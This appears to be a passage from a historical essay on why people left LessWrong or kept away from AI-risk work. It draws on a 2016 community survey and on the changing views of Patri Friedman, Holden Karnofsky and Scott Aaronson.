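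If so, no single change would have satisfied most of the critics, and LessWrong users could not dismiss them all as people who hadn't read the site's posts. People who had read and commented on the site had more complaints on average than everyone else. They objected to jargon more often, which is surprising, since they had presumably learned it. They were less likely to object to the focus on AI or to the criticism of science. Perhaps people who disliked those things never started commenting, or perhaps those who commented came to share the site's views, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

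### What would have brought people back

ingres also asked what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong. About 1,300 to 1,500 people answered each of these questions:

| Feature of a successor site | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas against data | 78.3% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
| Attention to outside sources | 70.9% | 28.2% | 0.9% |
| Experts | 55.6% | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| "Real world" action | 53.8% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
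| Focus on self-improvement | 50.7% | 40.2% | 9.1% |
| Academic or formal style | 31.9% | 56.3% | 11.8% |
| Intense environment | 19.6% | 64.2% | 16.2% |
| Focus on AI | 12.6% | 56.3% | 31.1% |

These answers are a better guide than the written complaints, because far more people gave them. Only 20 people complained in writing of narrow scholarship, but 71% wanted more attention to outside sources, so that criticism was much more common than the written answers suggest. Only 16% wanted a less intense environment, and slightly more wanted a more intense one, though people who found the forum too harsh may have lost touch with it by 2016.

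AI was the only item in the table that more people wanted to reduce than increase. Still, most wanted the amount to stay the same, and someone could want fewer posts about AI on a rationality site without doubting that AI was dangerous.

When asked whether they would consider rejoining LessWrong, 668 people said they had never left, 557 said yes, 205 said yes under certain conditions and 216 said no. So 78% of the 978 who had left were at least open to returning. It is strange that 668 said they had never left, because only about 350 people described themselves as active on LessWrong. Some of the 668 probably took the question to be about the wider community. One reader added people who were active only in LessWrong meetups to the 350, but this still left about a quarter of the 668 unexplained.

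The people who set conditions for coming back mostly wanted better things to read. ingres summarized their answers as "Content, content, content" and concluded that no improvement to the software would make up for a lack of content. By then the site was very quiet, and 85% of those who answered a question about commenting had not posted a comment in the past year.

This seems to make bad manners a minor cause of the decline, but harsh comments can discourage writers too. In a LessWrong discussion of the results, one user argued that posting there had become unrewarding because so many posts met with downvotes and critical comments, while a lukewarm reception on a personal blog was less visible. Another user had tried to console a writer who was upset by a weak response on LessWrong by pointing out that a personal blog would have brought even less. If harsh comments had driven away the writers,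 readers would later have complained that there was nothing to read. ingres seems to have suspected something similar, and recommended Scott Alexander's rule that every comment should be at least two of true, kind and necessary. ingres thought that following this rule would do a lot to stop the site driving people off as soon as they arrived.

### A pleasant waste of time

Some people may have left because LessWrong wasn't doing them any good. Patri Friedman argued in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction*, in September 2010, that the site wasn't helping its readers. He said he seldom took the time to write posts for it, but he didn't announce that he was leaving.

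Friedman was interested in "instrumental rationality", or being effective at achieving one's goals. He thought most people know roughly what they should be doing but struggle to do it instead of something more enjoyable. In his view, a blog trains people to be distracted because it is a stream of short, entertaining posts, and a blog about rationality is worse because it also lets them feel that they are improving themselves. He considered the Harry Potter novel less harmful because its readers knew they were being entertained.

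Friedman compared the site with research on how people acquire expertise. The practice recommended in that research takes effort, targets a particular skill and is not inherently enjoyable, and a coach often chooses the exercises. Watching someone else perform the skill doesn't count. Friedman proposed local groups that would meet in person, more like a gym or a martial arts school than a bar, with paid teachers and a written body of knowledge that people kept revising. He wanted the groups to start from the best existing self-help books rather than reinvent them. He wondered whether Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute had avoided setting up such groups because they so disliked anything that resembled a cult. If he was right, the accusation that the community was a cult had made the site less useful to the people who stayed.

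Several commenters replied that they read LessWrong for fun or to learn about biases and existential risk. Friedman accepted that reading it was probably good for them and added a clarification to the post. Another user later noticed that the friends who agreed with Friedman were mainly looking for ways to improve their own lives and businesses.

The survey supports Friedman's explanation at least as well as it supports complaints about tone. Half of the respondents wanted more self-improvement and 54% wanted more practical action, and "too much theory" was near the top of both lists of written complaints. But someone who left for this reason might still have supported AI safety. Friedman himself thought that understanding existential risks was important for anyone deciding how to help the world. A reader could learn about the danger from a few posts, decide that the rest of the site wasn't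 worth reading, and still give money to the institute.

### Karnofsky's first answer

Karnofsky thought the subject was important from the start. In *Singularity Summit*, a GiveWell blog post from June 2010, he wrote that the risks and potential benefits of AI were enormous, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for a donor. He planned to attend its conference and said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

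When readers pressed him in the comments, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he found the arguments for the institute's work so uncompelling that he couldn't comfortably put its chance of success above any threshold, however low. It also bothered him that the case for existential risk charities would have sounded equally good almost regardless of the facts, including who was doing the work and what they proposed.

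Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that people can be confident a probability is above some minimum even when they can't say exactly what it is. For example, he didn't know how likely copper prices were to do very well over 30 years, but he put the odds at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that anyone who was equally sure of a minimum for the institute should reach a different conclusion from his. In January 2012, a few months before his long critique of the institute, he wrote that he still stood by all three points of the original post.

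### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was advocating work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy was funding it. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) briefly explains why he changed his mind. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a much longer explanation, in which he reviews his opinions since 2007.

He wrote that the lack of impressive endorsements, one of his complaints in 2012, had been the most important fact about the institute. He assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at their objection was that advanced AI would be a tool rather than an agent, the distinction he had emphasized in 2012.

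Another reason for his doubt, which he had left out of the 2012 critique, was that the staff seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well before anyone else. Many supporters also relied on the kind of Pascal's mugging argument that the institute itself rejected. People in the wider community seemed to reach extraordinary conclusions by simple logic without investigating much. When he tried such arguments on friends, the arguments generally struck them as "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

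He did not list tone among his reasons for staying away. He had found the community's style natural and appealing, including its tendency to value intense debate over politeness. But he distrusted his own liking for it. He suspected that he and the community both gave too much weight to arguments in a particular kind of language, and he tried to become more like people who had accomplished things. His closest complaint about manners was that some people in the community had seemed "actively difficult to work with". He mentioned this alongside their failure to achieve fairly easy goals, as evidence about competence.

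Karnofsky also considered whether he had simply wanted to avoid associating with low-status people or arguments. It didn't feel that way to him, though he said he knew of no good way to check.

His opinion began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the danger. In 2014 he asked some AI researchers directly, and by June he guessed that they were neglecting the problem without good reason.

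### The effect of *Superintelligence*

The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. The book got a lot of favourable attention, whereas he would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing. He also saw no AI researchers use his own argument about tools and agents, which suggested that it had never been the unstated reason for their silence.

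A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that it wasn't clear that anyone had thought about the problem more than Bostrom or the institute's staff. He decided to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsements in future.

So Karnofsky was mostly waiting for respected endorsers, or for the experts' objections. He also disagreed with part of the argument, but new evidence weakened that disagreement. Progress in deep learning made it seem harder to see how an AI reached its conclusions, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, made agents look easier to build than he had assumed. The institute had also become better organized, but he didn't say that its writers had become more modest or polite.

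In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2016) thought the book had done little for people who were already interested, but had made many others willing to express concern about AI. In Peter's view, it looked academic and neutral enough to cite, while similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI had not seemed prestigious enough. This is one observer's impression, but it fits Karnofsky's report of researchers who were afraid of looking unserious.

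The change had mixed effects on MIRI's funding. Peter wrote that MIRI had received one large grant from Open Philanthropy, which it probably couldn't have got while mainstream researchers thought its concerns too far-fetched to discuss. But donations from its usual supporters had stagnated. Peter suspected that the old division between people who worried about AI and people who promoted it had encouraged the first group to donate. If so, the outsider status that kept some potential supporters away had also attracted others.

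### Aaronson's two explanations

Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008 after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would merge with machines by about 2045. He explained why he was not spending his life worrying about the Singularity. Besides thinking that other people already had the subject covered, he gave four reasons:

- Researchers had much easier questions to answer first. He avoided working directly on the most famous problem in his own field for the same reason.
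- The further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.
- The "Doomsday Argument" made him wary of optimism. It holds that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, which makes a long and crowded future less probable.
- His own experience of AI research suggested that human-level AI would take many more centuries, or even millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

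None of these was a complaint about anyone's manner. Aaronson joked about the "Singulatarian religion", but he thought it deserved a response, and he had been reading Overcoming Bias for two years. He saw even Kurzweil as a humane idealist rather than a fanatic.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He said that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible a hundred years before they arrived, and still looked fifty years off five years before. Aaronson's estimate turned out to be far too long, and he later said that even the rationalists had underestimated how soon the AI revolution would come.

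Aaronson returned to the question in June 2025 in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, written after a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. He explained why he had taken so long to call himself a rationalist, although he had shared most of the community's interests and opinions for at least 15 years. His first reason was that he had found the others "bizarrely, inexplicably obsessed" with AI and didn't see why they had picked that danger over all the rest. By the time he wrote the post, he had withdrawn this objection because of what had happened since.

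The other three reasons were social. Many rationalists were in their twenties and lived in shared houses, while Aaronson was a married professor with two children. He also thought the community had some of the "vibes" of a cult, with Yudkowsky as a guru who wrote in parables and taught that a select few had to steer the future of the world. The deepest reason, he said, was his fear that colleagues and strangers on the internet would sneer at him if he joined.

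By 2025 many rationalists had children. At the conference, Aaronson saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else, and thought a new generation had largely taken over from him. Aaronson also felt more secure in his own life and cared less about the sneers, though he said his beliefs had not changed.

The community's manner did put Aaronson off, but mainly from joining it. In 2008 he doubted the danger from AI because of problems he saw in the argument. He later credited new evidence with changing his mind, and did not mention Bostrom's book or any other endorsement as a reason. He was spending some of his time on AI alignment before he decided to call himself a rationalist.

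The two essays answer different questions, which may explain why he gave social reasons only in the second. He may also have developed those reasons after 2008, or had them then and kept them to himself. People rarely admit to avoiding a group for fear of ridicule, particularly while they still fear it. His account of that fear is good first-hand evidence for the last step in multifoliaterose's explanation, that people keep away from a cause to avoid being associated with it. Most of the earlier evidence for that step was second-hand.

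### People who never returned

Karnofsky and Aaronson were not typical newcomers. Both had read the community's blogs for years and knew some of its leading members. Donors kept asking Karnofsky about the institute, so he had a professional reason to look again. Someone who gave up after two pages had no such reason, and would probably have returned to the subject only if they came across it somewhere else.

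They are also easy to find because they changed their minds, which gave them more to write about than someone who dismissed the cause in 2009 and never thought about it again. So we can't tell from their two essays whether most of the people who held back eventually returned or almost none did. We also can't infer from two such articulate people how often manner, argument or a lack of endorsers decided the matter for everyone else.

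The survey has a similar gap. Even the 216 people who said they would not rejoin LessWrong were still close enough to the community to hear about the survey and start a questionnaire that took a median of 40 minutes.

Some of those who left may have returned to the cause without rejoining the community. A programmer who was put off by LessWrong in 2010 could have read *Superintelligence* in 2014, taken a job in AI safety and never mentioned the forum to anyone. This person would not appear in the survey or the essays, either as someone the early community lost or as someone who came back.
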